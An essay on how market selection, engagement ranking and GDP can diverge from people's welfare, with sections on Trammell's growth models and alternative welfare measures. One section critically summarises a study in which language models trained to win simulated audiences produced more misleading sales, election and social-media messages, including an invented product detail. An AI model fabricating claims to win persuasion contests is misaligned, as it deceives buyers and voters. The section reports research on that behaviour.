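Selection rewards a firm for serving its customers only if serving them badly costs it money. Suppose a café can save $1 a cup by using cheaper beans, which make the coffee worth $3 less to each customer. If customers can tell before they buy, and a rival next door still sells the better coffee, the café would have to cut its price by $3 to keep them. It would earn $2 less per cup, so it keeps the good beans.

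Suppose a café can save $1 a cup by switching to worse beans, and customers find out only when they drink the coffee. The café gains $1 today but risks their future business. If it earns $2 a cup, losing a single later visit makes the switch unprofitable. A station kiosk serving travellers who never come back doesn't face this risk. It can use the saving to undercut a kiosk that sells better coffee, so competition makes the coffee worse. If the café has no rival, its regulars may also keep coming, as long as the worse coffee is still worth the price to them. And if the cheaper beans taste just as good but come from a farm that pollutes a river, even regulars who know this have no selfish reason to leave.

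Repeat business is good evidence that a product benefits customers only if they could easily stop buying it, and addiction makes stopping hard. Patients came back for OxyContin for years, and pharmacies kept filling their prescriptions. grecowansley adds that McKinsey consultants proposed that Purdue pay its distributors a rebate whenever a patient overdosed on a drug they had sold.

### What shareholders want

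A company's shareholders may also want things that reduce its profit. In 1970, Friedman argued that executives should do what the owners want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that serving shareholders is a suitable aim for many public companies, but deny that this means maximising the share price. Many shareholders care about more than money, and pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want their company to do the same.

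Friedman's supporters can reply that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes. That works when repairing a harm costs no more than avoiding it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

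To illustrate their model, suppose a company can earn $100 million with a dirty process that does $50 million of damage to outsiders, or $80 million with a clean one. The clean process is better by $30 million once the damage is counted. Each shareholder gives the damage some weight λ, from 0 if they are indifferent to it to 1 if they count it like their own money. A shareholder votes for the clean process if 80 > 100 − 50λ, which means λ > 0.4. A manager who maximises market value will choose the dirty process even if every shareholder would vote against it.

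The investors' objection to the dirty process does not show up in the share price. In the model, people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so the same investors would pay full price for shares in a company that was already dirty. Takeovers add to the pressure to use the dirty process, as the legal scholar Einer Elhauge had pointed out. A bidder could buy the clean company for $80 million, switch processes, and own a company worth $100 million.

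Friedman is still right about charity in this model. If the clean process earned only $50 million, choosing it would amount to spending $50 million of the shareholders' money to prevent $50 million of damage, and the shareholders could donate that money themselves.

Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on such policies. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they report a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including some demands that may reduce market value. Some executives act without a vote. Slides by Zingales (2019), for a talk also titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, quote Ed Stack, head of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, on his decision about gun sales: "I don't really care what the financial implication is". This is consistent with Alchian's argument, since a firm that earns more than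 it needs to survive can afford to give up some of the excess.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers might use ethics as a cover for their own interests. Their proposal also leaves power with shareholders. A family living beside the dirty factory gets no vote, and its interests count only as far as shareholders care about them.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertisers, so they profit when users stay longer. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such ranking matches what users say they want.

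In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared them with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

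Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when their feed is ranked by engagement. The conflict between what held users' attention and what they said they wanted was mainly about politics, so the audit doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that put the tweets users said they wanted first. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave users what they asked for might therefore reinforce their political loyalties.

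The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which came from the engagement ranking. The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and it measured immediate reactions, which may not last. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of their ranking algorithms on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months, but it could not measure how ranking changes what people post. Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts test the effect on wellbeing more directly.

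### Language models trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competing for an audience changes language models. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote two sales pitches for the same product, based on its Amazon description. Twenty customers with different biographies, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each model to write pitches like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

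They repeated this with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for misleading claims. The table gives the results of training that included the comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
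|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The paper's headline figures are relative changes, which can sound larger than the absolute ones. Its most striking result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. That increase is substantial, but Llama's rate fell on the same task. The reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama, whose rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. This rise could easily be noise, because three checks of the untrained model's pitches gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%. The abstract also pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3%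 gain in sales from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

The evidence is stronger when the results are combined. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons across both models. When they described the simulated audience by demographic traits such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

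One of the trained models advertised a watch case as made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Nobody had asked the model to invent details, but training reinforced whatever helped a pitch win, much as the petrol stations determined which travellers could keep going.

Real people also found the trained model more persuasive. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said its product description would make them more likely to buy than the one from the untrained model. But they never received the products, so they had no chance to discover a false claim, return the goods or warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication, which would reduce the problem. They also point out that AI assistants may increasingly shop for people, which would make a simulated customer a more realistic model of the buyer.

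### Exit, reputation and law

A watch owner who expected silicone and got hard plastic can leave a bad review and buy from someone else next time. Sellers who deceive buyers also risk breaking the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive sales practices. Companies set their own limits as well. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, although they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

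In Alchian's terms, rules such as fines for deception change which firms survive, without requiring any manager to become more honest. But the fines have to be large enough to make deception unprofitable. If deception earns a firm $10 million and regulators catch one case in ten, a fine of less than $100 million leaves deception profitable on average.

Purdue's case shows that correction happens but can be slow. The company and some of its executives pleaded guilty to crimes, and the company went bankrupt. Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, agreed to a settlement of around $7 billion after two decades of overdose deaths. Regulation had also failed at the start, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved OxyContin. The official chiefly responsible later took a job at Purdue.

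One reader of grecowansley's essay supports using taxes and liability law to make harmful conduct unprofitable, but warns against trying to correct every side effect of trade. The reader argues that politicians tend to use tools such as tariffs far beyond the cases that justify them. grecowansley mentions another check, the consciences of employees who have to carry out a company's plans. This check would disappear in automated firms that no longer need people.

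## National accounts: what GDP adds up and when it misleads

Governments watch GDP and rarely judge an economy by its firms' profits. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting the same work twice. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour.

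Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up either spending or income. The spending version is household consumption, private investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports, which other countries produced. The income version adds up wages, profits, rent and interest. The two should match, because whatever a buyer spends becomes somebody's income. State schools and most other government services have no market price, so statisticians usually value them at what they cost to run. If a school teaches better on the same budget, the improvement may therefore not raise GDP.

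### Why governments wanted the number

In 1932 the United States was three years into the Great Depression, and nobody knew how far output had fallen. Senator Robert La Follette believed that federal spending could help end the slump, and deciding where to spend required better data, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The Senate asked the Department of Commerce for estimates, and the department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from a private research institute to produce them. His report, the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32*, reached the Senate in January 1934. National income had fallen 30%, adjusted for prices, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part 2*.

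The British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that government spending could lift an economy out of a slump, and he soon used Kuznets's estimates to work out how much each extra dollar of spending would add to American output. He arrived at about $2.50, according to Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*. At that rate, a government could make up a $100 billion fall in output by spending an extra $40 billion.

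Kuznets warned readers of his report that a definite number makes the thing it measures seem equally simple, and that the temptation to oversimplify is greatest when social groups are fighting over policy. He denied that a 30% fall in national income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice another's income is twice as well off.

Kuznets hoped for a total that would come closer to welfare. In 1937 he suggested subtracting spending that does people a disservice, including all spending on armaments, in a passage that Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* takes from Diane Coyle's history of GDP. But during the Second World War, officials needed to know how much the economy could produce for the army while still supplying civilians. So in 1942 the Department of Commerce began publishing gross national product, a measure closely related to GDP that includes military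 spending.

### What the total leaves out

Kuznets's list of omissions began with unpaid work in the family. A meal cooked in a restaurant adds its full price to GDP, whereas the same meal cooked at home adds only the price of the ingredients. GDP can therefore change when people start or stop charging for work, even if they do the same amount of it. According to an article in Social Europe, British and American growth figures for the 1970s and 1980s rose partly because more married women took paid jobs.

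AI may be moving work the other way. In the article's example, a British lawyer might charge £12,000 to settle a dead parent's estate, but a chatbot can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free. If the family uses the chatbot, GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee, even though the family still settles the estate and has £12,000 to spend on something else.

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, sorted about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products and found that more than 86% of conversations took place outside work. They estimate that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes a week on household tasks, the unpaid gain would be worth about $100 billion, or roughly 0.3% of a year's GDP. They assumed the 30 minutes because their data cover what people asked, not whether the answers saved them time.

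Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households to study where the time saved by ChatGPT went. Because people who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who don't (they may have just started a course, for example), the researchers compared households by their browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions a chatbot could later perform were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The researchers estimate that adoption raised leisure browsing more than fourfold and left time on productive tasks, such as job searches, unchanged. Using a model of how households divide their time, they infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

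Those estimates are large enough to warrant caution. A household one standard deviation more exposed to ChatGPT in this sense was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it. To estimate the impact of adoption, the method in effect multiplies small differences in leisure by about 40, and it would magnify any other link between browsing in 2021 and later leisure just as much. Blank and colleagues control for demographics, region and broad browsing habits, but their records cover only home computers, not phones.

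Free services such as online maps also benefit people far more than they add to GDP. GDP leaves out the harm from pollution too. If a factory's smoke gives its neighbours asthma, GDP includes the factory's output and the neighbours' medical bills, but subtracts nothing for their illness. An extra $1 million of output raises GDP by the same amount whether the money goes to one rich family or a thousand poor ones.

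Statisticians could in principle fill many of these gaps by asking people what they would pay for a free app, cleaner air or better weather, and including each at that price. But in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that even with perfect prices, a deeper problem would remain in how real GDP combines different goods.

### Why spending shares can work as weights

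Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. If we ignore investment, government spending and trade, its growth rate is *g* = Σ *σᵢgᵢ*, where *gᵢ* is the growth rate of the quantity of good *i* and *σᵢ* is that good's share of spending. If people spend 80% of their money on food and 20% on phones, and the quantity of food grows by 1% and the quantity of phones by 10%, real GDP grows by 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

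Statisticians keep updating the shares, a method called chain-weighting, because weights based on old prices can become absurd. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, imagines that someone finds a much cheaper way to make caviar and invents a car that runs on it. Measured output might rise enormously at the old price of caviar, although the world would look much the same.

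This formula measures utility exactly if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that they all divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions, however rich they are. A utility function *U* can then represent their preferences so that doubling everything in the basket doubles *U*.

Trammell proves this using Euler's theorem. Let *Uᵢ* be the extra utility from one more unit of good *i*, and *xᵢ* the quantity people consume. Because doubling the basket doubles utility, the theorem implies that total utility *U* equals the sum of *Uᵢxᵢ* over all goods. If each quantity grows at rate *gᵢ*, utility rises by the sum of *Uᵢxᵢgᵢ*. Utility's growth rate is therefore an average of the goods' growth rates, weighted by *Uᵢxᵢ/U*. When people take prices as given and buy the best basket they can afford, *Uᵢ* is proportional to the price of good *i*. Each good's weight is then its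 share of total spending, which is also its weight in real GDP.

In such an economy, higher real GDP always means higher utility. Utility depends only on what people have now, so real GDP does too, regardless of whether food or phones became plentiful first.

Real preferences are not homothetic. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When preferences are not homothetic, real GDP can be path-dependent, meaning it depends on the route an economy took as well as where it ended up.

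Suppose everyone's utility is ln *f* + *q*, where *f* is units of food and *q* is the number of concerts. Each extra unit of food is worth less than the last, while every concert is worth the same, and food's share of spending is 1/(1 + *q*). People start with one unit of food and one concert, and end with two units of food and three concerts. If food doubles first, while it is half of spending, real GDP rises to 2.83 times its original level. If concerts triple first, food is only a quarter of spending when it doubles, and real GDP rises to only 2.38 times its original level. People end up with the same food and concerts either way, but measured real GDP is 19% higher if food doubles first.

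### Food and string quartets

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses a similar example to show that real GDP can be higher where people are worse off. An economy produces only food until people invent string quartets. Productivity grows by 5% a year in food and 1% a year in quartets. There is a limit to the utility anyone can get from either good, since even an infinite supply of apples is worth only so much on a given day.

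For example, suppose the utility from *c* units of either good is *c*/(1 + *c*), a special case of their formula. One unit then gives 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and no amount gives more than 1. People always divide their labour to get the most utility. When quartets are invented, the whole workforce could produce either one unit of food or a quarter of a unit of quartets. The first worker to switch from farming to music would then add as much utility as they took away, so quartets' share of spending starts at zero and rises gradually. Growth compounds continuously, and real GDP starts at 1.

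| Years after the invention | Quartets' share of spending | GDP growth with quartets | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP without | Utility with quartets | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 54% | 2.9% | 7.2 | 12.2 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 85% | 1.6% | 20.9 | 148 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

After a century, the world where quartets were never invented has about seven times the real GDP of the world with quartets, but its people are worse off. They have 148 units of food, compared with 22 in the other world. The extra 126 units add less than 0.04 to utility, while quartets add 0.37.

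Growth slows because people have nearly all the food they can enjoy and shift their spending to quartets, which improve slowly. This is the Baumol effect. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a quartet still took four musicians as long to play as it always had, while factory workers had become far more productive. As productive industries raise wages, concert halls have to pay more too, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of spending goes to them, and overall growth falls towards the rate of the slow sector, which is 1% in the example.

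Even if GDP is meant to measure production and need not track welfare, a figure one-seventh as high as the other world's poorly describes what the world with quartets can produce. That world can produce 148 units of food if it gives up music, so it can make everything the other world can, as well as quartets.

Real GDP also depends on an economy's history. Suppose that, at the end of the century, quartets gradually become harder to produce until nobody plays them. The musicians go back to farming, and the economy produces 148 units of food, the same as the world that never had quartets. Yet its real GDP falls further below 20.9, because the loss of quartets counts as negative growth and nothing undoes the slow growth of the century before.

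### Comparing possible futures

Trammell accepts that GDP is useful. Someone about to live in a random country should almost always hope for one with a high GDP, and someone about to live in a random decade or century of a country's history should hope for one when its GDP was high. But he claims that GDP is only weakly linked to how well people live across technology paths, the different ways technology could develop from here. He writes that if someone phoned from 2046 to say which of two futures had happened, we should often hope for the one in which GDP had grown more slowly.

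To show how both statements can be true, he imagines a list of goods that people might invent. Food output would grow by 5% a year, quartets by half that rate, haircuts by a third of it, and so on. A society that invents the first *n* goods eventually grows by (5/*n*)% a year, so every invention makes people better off but lowers growth. It is still true that countries that can afford more of the existing goods are better places to live, bad harvests make people worse off, and later centuries are more prosperous than earlier ones. Historical data would therefore show a strong link between GDP and prosperity, although the two would move in opposite directions across possible futures.

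Trammell gives two reasons why a greater variety of goods could slow measured growth. First, researchers have to divide their efforts among more products. Second, if producers get better at making something through practice, they get less practice with an expensive new good that sells in small quantities. Some new goods still improve quickly, and Trammell gives semiconductors as an example.

In a more extreme model by Trammell, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet real GDP keeps growing at the same rate. He uses books as an example. Anyone can open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, each good's share of spending has fallen to zero by the time its supply becomes unlimited.

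Trammell declines to say how likely each technology path is, and nobody can calculate the correlation he has in mind without those probabilities. His claim that this correlation is weak is a judgement, since his models prove only that it could be.

### Growth after full automation

Trammell's 2025 example applies the argument to an automated economy. At first people make a single good, and output grows by 2% a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both rises by 30% a year. People put all the extra capacity into the new good, until the old one makes up only 1/67 of spending. After that, output of the old good grows by 100% a year while output of the new one stays constant, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5%, a year. Without the new good, GDP would have grown by 100% a year, but everyone would have been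 worse off.

Jess Riedel objected in the comments that this is basically the Baumol effect, and that the result comes from the shape of the utility function. Riedel argued that people would have begun to shift towards the second good at some point anyway, and saw little reason to expect AI to trigger this shift when earlier technologies had not. On this view, the past is a reasonable guide to growth after automation. Trammell replied that advances that automate existing work would probably also create products that people would never otherwise have made, so the two changes could well arrive together. He conceded that he would be surprised if the effect of these new products alone outweighed the direct boost to growth. The new products could also add to the boost if they improve faster than average.

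In his 2026 essay, Trammell also considers self-replicating robots, which provide a powerful argument for explosive growth. Suppose robots can make everything, including more robots. If each robot could build *A* new robots a year, and society devotes a share *s* of robots' work to building them, the number of robots grows at the rate *s* × *A*. If *A* = 2 and half of their work goes into new robots, the number doubles every year, even if technology doesn't improve. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he thinks robots could eventually do better.

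If people kept buying goods in the same proportions as they got richer (homothetic preferences), real GDP would grow as fast as the robots. In practice, people might shift their spending to goods that machines produce more slowly, or to goods that robots multiply even faster. Trammell's central guess for a fully automated economy is that growth would peak at a million to ten million times today's rate, but he gives a one in four chance that it would peak at less than ten times today's rate. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, would hold GDP back before full automation got that far. Together these imply about an even chance (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate.

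Some of these limits have little to do with how well people live. Trammell points out that if the limit were natural beaches, a government could make GDP explode by banning beach rentals. The ban would remove a slow-growing item from the average, but it would make people worse off.

### The case for GDP

An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends GDP on the grounds that people value most of what it includes and that countries with a higher real GDP per person tend to have longer lives, lower infant mortality, more schooling and more leisure. Someone born in Japan can expect to live to about 85, compared with about 55 in Nigeria, where GDP per person is several times lower. The pattern also holds within rich countries. European regions with a higher GDP per person had longer life expectancy between 2008 and 2019, and American metropolitan areas with a higher GDP per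 person, adjusted for the cost of living, had higher real incomes and more jobs.

In 2016 Peter Klenow and Charles Jones, Trammell's co-author, combined consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy into one measure of welfare. Across countries, it had a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, but the median gap between the two was still about 35%. Western European countries were closer to the United States in welfare than in income, while poorer countries were further behind (World Economic Forum, 2016). From the 1980s to the mid-2000s, welfare grew by 3% a year and income by 2%, so living standards doubled in 24 years rather than the 36 that income growth alone would imply.

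These correlations do not show how much of the benefit came from growth. Richer countries can afford better hospitals and cleaner water, but healthy, educated people also produce more. Cato accepts that part of the link is arithmetic, because some of the alternative measures include income.

Cato also argues that when GDP is wrong, it mostly understates progress. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that artificial light took about 300,000 times as much labour to obtain in early Babylonia as it does today, and ordinary price indices miss falls of that size. Cato's other example is weaker. It cites Trammell and Jones, who infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying that living standards in the United States have risen at least fivefold since 1940, compared with a doubling by the conventional method. The doubling, which Cato treats as what GDP shows, is the rise in utility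 that Trammell and Jones calculate from consumption growth of 2% a year. Growth at that rate since 1940 also multiplies consumption more than fivefold.

Cato and Trammell agree that GDP leaves out things that matter, and that countries with a higher GDP are generally better places to live. They disagree about whether the historical record justifies preferring whatever makes GDP grow faster. Cato thinks it does, but accepts that some policies that raise growth would still be wrong for other reasons. Trammell thinks the record reflects how fast new goods happened to improve relative to old ones, and that the pattern may not hold if technology develops differently.

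Cato's case is strong for decisions about tariffs or taxes over the next few years, when the range of goods will hardly change. It is much weaker for a choice between technologies that will develop over decades. Comparing Japan with Nigeria cannot settle that choice, because both countries draw on the same inventions. Settling it would require comparing worlds that had invented different things, and nobody can observe more than one.

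The disagreement affects how governments might prepare for AI. Trammell suggests policies that take effect only when the economy passes an agreed threshold, such as a basic income that starts to grow once owners of capital receive 80% of all income. A threshold of 20% annual GDP growth might never be reached, even after machines had taken over all production, because new goods could keep measured growth below that level.

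## Measures proposed in place of GDP

Anyone who wants to replace GDP has to decide how much health, free time or a forest is worth compared with consumption. Economists have mostly tried to infer these values from people's choices. The United Nations has instead proposed publishing many separate figures.

### A random life in France

In 2005, GDP per person in France was 67% of the American level, but French people lived longer, worked less and had more equal consumption. Jones and Klenow (2016) combine these facts in *Beyond GDP?* by imagining someone who will live a whole life as a random person in one country, and so might be rich or poor and might die young. France's score is the percentage of American consumption at which this person would be indifferent between a random life in the United States and one in France. The score gives a numerical form to an idea like Hayek's test of choosing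 a society for children whose place in it would depend on chance.

In a simplified version of their model, the value of a life is *e* × (*ū* + ln *c* − *w* − *σ*²/2), where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *w* is the burden of working and *σ*² measures inequality in consumption. Inequality lowers the value because extra consumption adds less utility the more a person already consumes, so the risk of being poor outweighs an equal chance of being rich. The constant *ū* helps set how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption.

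The table applies the estimates that Jones and Klenow obtained from detailed household surveys, one adjustment at a time.

| Adjustment | Effect on France's score | France relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person only | | 67.2% |
| Smaller share of income consumed | −14% | 57.7% |
| Longer lives (80.1 years, compared with 77.4) | +17% | 67.4% |
| Less work (535 hours a year per person, compared with 877) | +9% | 73.2% |
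| More equal consumption | +11% | 81.1% |
| More equal working hours | +13% | 91.8% |

Equal working hours matter because, in the model, the burden of work rises with the square of the hours worked. An extra hour is therefore worse for someone who already works long days.

The effect of longer lives depends heavily on *ū*. French lives are about 3.5% longer, and a year of French life is worth about 4.3 in the model, in units where 0.01 is worth 1% of consumption. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 15 log points, or 16%, close to the 17% from the full data. Jones and Klenow chose *ū* so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American would be worth $6 million, based on studies of what people pay for safety. At $3 million, longer lives would have counted for roughly half as much.

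The same formula gives much lower values for life in poor countries. In an online appendix, Jones and Klenow report that the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth about $200,000 in China and $10,000 in Malawi. Life expectancy was lower in the Malawian data (about 50) than in the South African data (61), yet short lives reduce Malawi's score by 32% and South Africa's by 43%. This is because a lost year counts for less in the model when people have less to consume during it. For some people in the poorest countries, the model even implies that an average year of life is worse than being dead.

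Jones and Klenow consider this treatment of the poorest countries extreme. They also calculate how much consumption in each country would have to rise to match American welfare. That method values lost years at the American level, which makes the gap between rich and poor countries much larger. They used the first method for their main results because it was more conservative.

Welfare scores also depend on a judgement about the future. Singapore's income was 117% of the American level, but its welfare score was only 57%, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*. Singaporeans worked long hours, and the country consumed less than half its GDP because it invested so much. Investment can raise consumption later, so a score based on present consumption may understate the welfare of a country that is still building up its capital.

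The measure assumes that everyone has the same preferences, and it leaves out illness, public safety, political freedom and the natural environment. These choices matter even though the measure correlates closely with GDP. The richest country in the detailed sample had more than 64 times the income of the poorest, so even a 50% adjustment barely changes the overall pattern, but it can still change a comparison between two countries with similar incomes.

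Jones and Klenow also start from measured real consumption, so their measure has the same difficulty with new goods as real GDP. They acknowledge in the appendix that the international price comparisons behind their data do not account for differences in variety.

### What people pay to avoid small risks

Nathan Rothschild, then the richest person in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably have cured. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Faster, Please!) quotes this example from Trammell and Jones, who use it to argue that new goods can improve life in ways that more of the old ones cannot. To value new goods, they look at what people would give up to stay alive and enjoy all of them, instead of listing each good and estimating its worth.

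The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. If workers require $1,000 more a year to accept a job that kills one extra worker in 10,000 each year, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million.

To turn this into a measure of welfare, let *W* be the utility someone expects from the rest of their life, with death counted as zero. As before, *m* is their marginal utility of income. An extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death lowers the worker's expected utility by *W*/10,000, and the $1,000 raises it by 1,000*m*. If the worker is just willing to take the job, these amounts are equal, so *W* = $10 million × *m*. In general, *W* = VSL × *m*.

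A person's VSL is therefore also their lifetime utility multiplied by 1/*m*, the weight the market gives them under Negishi's theorem. Their VSL can be high because their life is good or because they are rich enough that an extra dollar matters little to them. Comparisons over time have to separate these two causes.

Nobody can observe *m*, but people's saving provides evidence about how fast it changes. Suppose someone can earn 5% interest and values utility next year 1% less than utility now. They will keep saving until a dollar spent now is worth the same to them as $1.05 spent next year. At that point *m* × 1.01 = 1.05 × next year's *m*, so *m* falls by about 4% over the year. In general, *m* grows at the rate of time preference *ρ* (1% here) minus the interest rate *i*. A product grows at the sum of its factors' growth rates, so:

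growth in lifetime utility = growth in the VSL + *ρ* − *i*

The person also has to allow for the chance of dying before they can spend their savings. Trammell and Jones assume that savers can buy annuities, which pay a higher return because the seller keeps the money when the saver dies. If the annuities are fairly priced, the extra return cancels out the risk of dying before spending the savings.

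The formula needs no price index, because the VSL and the interest rate can both be in ordinary dollars. If all prices double and nothing else changes, the VSL doubles and *m* halves, so *W* stays the same. The formula also captures improvements in life from any source, such as antibiotics, cleaner air or more freedom, as long as they affect what people would give up to stay alive.

In preliminary slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate that the American VSL grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With *ρ* at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, about a sevenfold increase over the period. They get about a fivefold increase if they assume the VSL rose in proportion to income. In their later working paper, they suggest lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold.

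The details are less convincing than the total. According to the slides, lifetime utility nearly tripled in the 1940s, rose by only about 12% in the 1950s and roughly doubled in the 1960s. Between 1980 and 2024 it fell by 0.5% a year, or about a fifth overall. Few people would say the average American life is a fifth less worth living than in 1980, so the VSL figures are probably not comparable. Those up to 1980 come from a study that applied one method to census data on wages and risky jobs, while the 2024 figure of $13.7 million is the one the Department of Transportation uses.

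Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubts that much can be learned from connecting the early estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) with the government's figure. The early estimates cover only men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education, whereas the government's figure does not vary by age or sex. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, note that VSL estimates differ widely even without comparing across decades, and argue that reporting their median creates a false impression of consensus.

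The choice of interest rate can reverse the result. The slides add one percentage point to the Treasury bill rate, because investors accept a low return on bills partly for their convenience. According to the working paper, if the right rate is four points above the bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The extra three points a year compound over 84 years to a factor of about 12, which turns a fivefold rise into a fall of about 60%.

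Trammell's post discusses other explanations for a rising value of a statistical life (VSL). People may have become more afraid of death without enjoying life more, for example because fewer of them believe in heaven. They may also believe that dangerous jobs have become riskier, even if the actual risk has not changed. Trammell regards the finding as a small piece of evidence for each of these explanations and for a large rise in utility.

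The measure's main value judgement is that the strength of someone's wish to avoid death is a sign of how good their life is. The measure also follows a representative person, so it cannot show whether the gains went to the rich or the poor.

Trammell and Jones suggest that the value of a statistical life (VSL) might capture benefits of AI that GDP misses. But a rising VSL would not be enough to show this, because people would also put a higher dollar value on their lives if extra dollars became less useful to them. Interest rates would be needed to help distinguish between these two explanations. The results for the United States depend so heavily on interest rates that the method is better suited to questioning the usual estimates than to replacing them.

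### What free services are worth

Suppose a million people would each pay up to $200 a year for a map service that costs $50. Their spending adds $50 million to GDP, and they gain $150 million of consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. If the service becomes free, the $50 million disappears from GDP at current prices, while consumer surplus rises to $200 million. The Hoover Institution's *Beyond GDP* describes this as a paradox, because falling prices can make life better while reducing the spending included in GDP.

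The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and their co-authors have proposed GDP-B, which adds to GDP the benefits (the B) people get from new and free goods. For a new free service, they estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have used it, and treat its launch as a fall from that price to zero. To find out how much people value the service, they run choice experiments that offer participants money to give it up for a time. When the researchers carry out some of the offers, participants have a reason to answer honestly.

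In one experiment, the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give up the site for a month. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. In 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson used a similar approach to estimate that generative AI produced a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in the United States in 2024, or roughly 0.3% of GDP.

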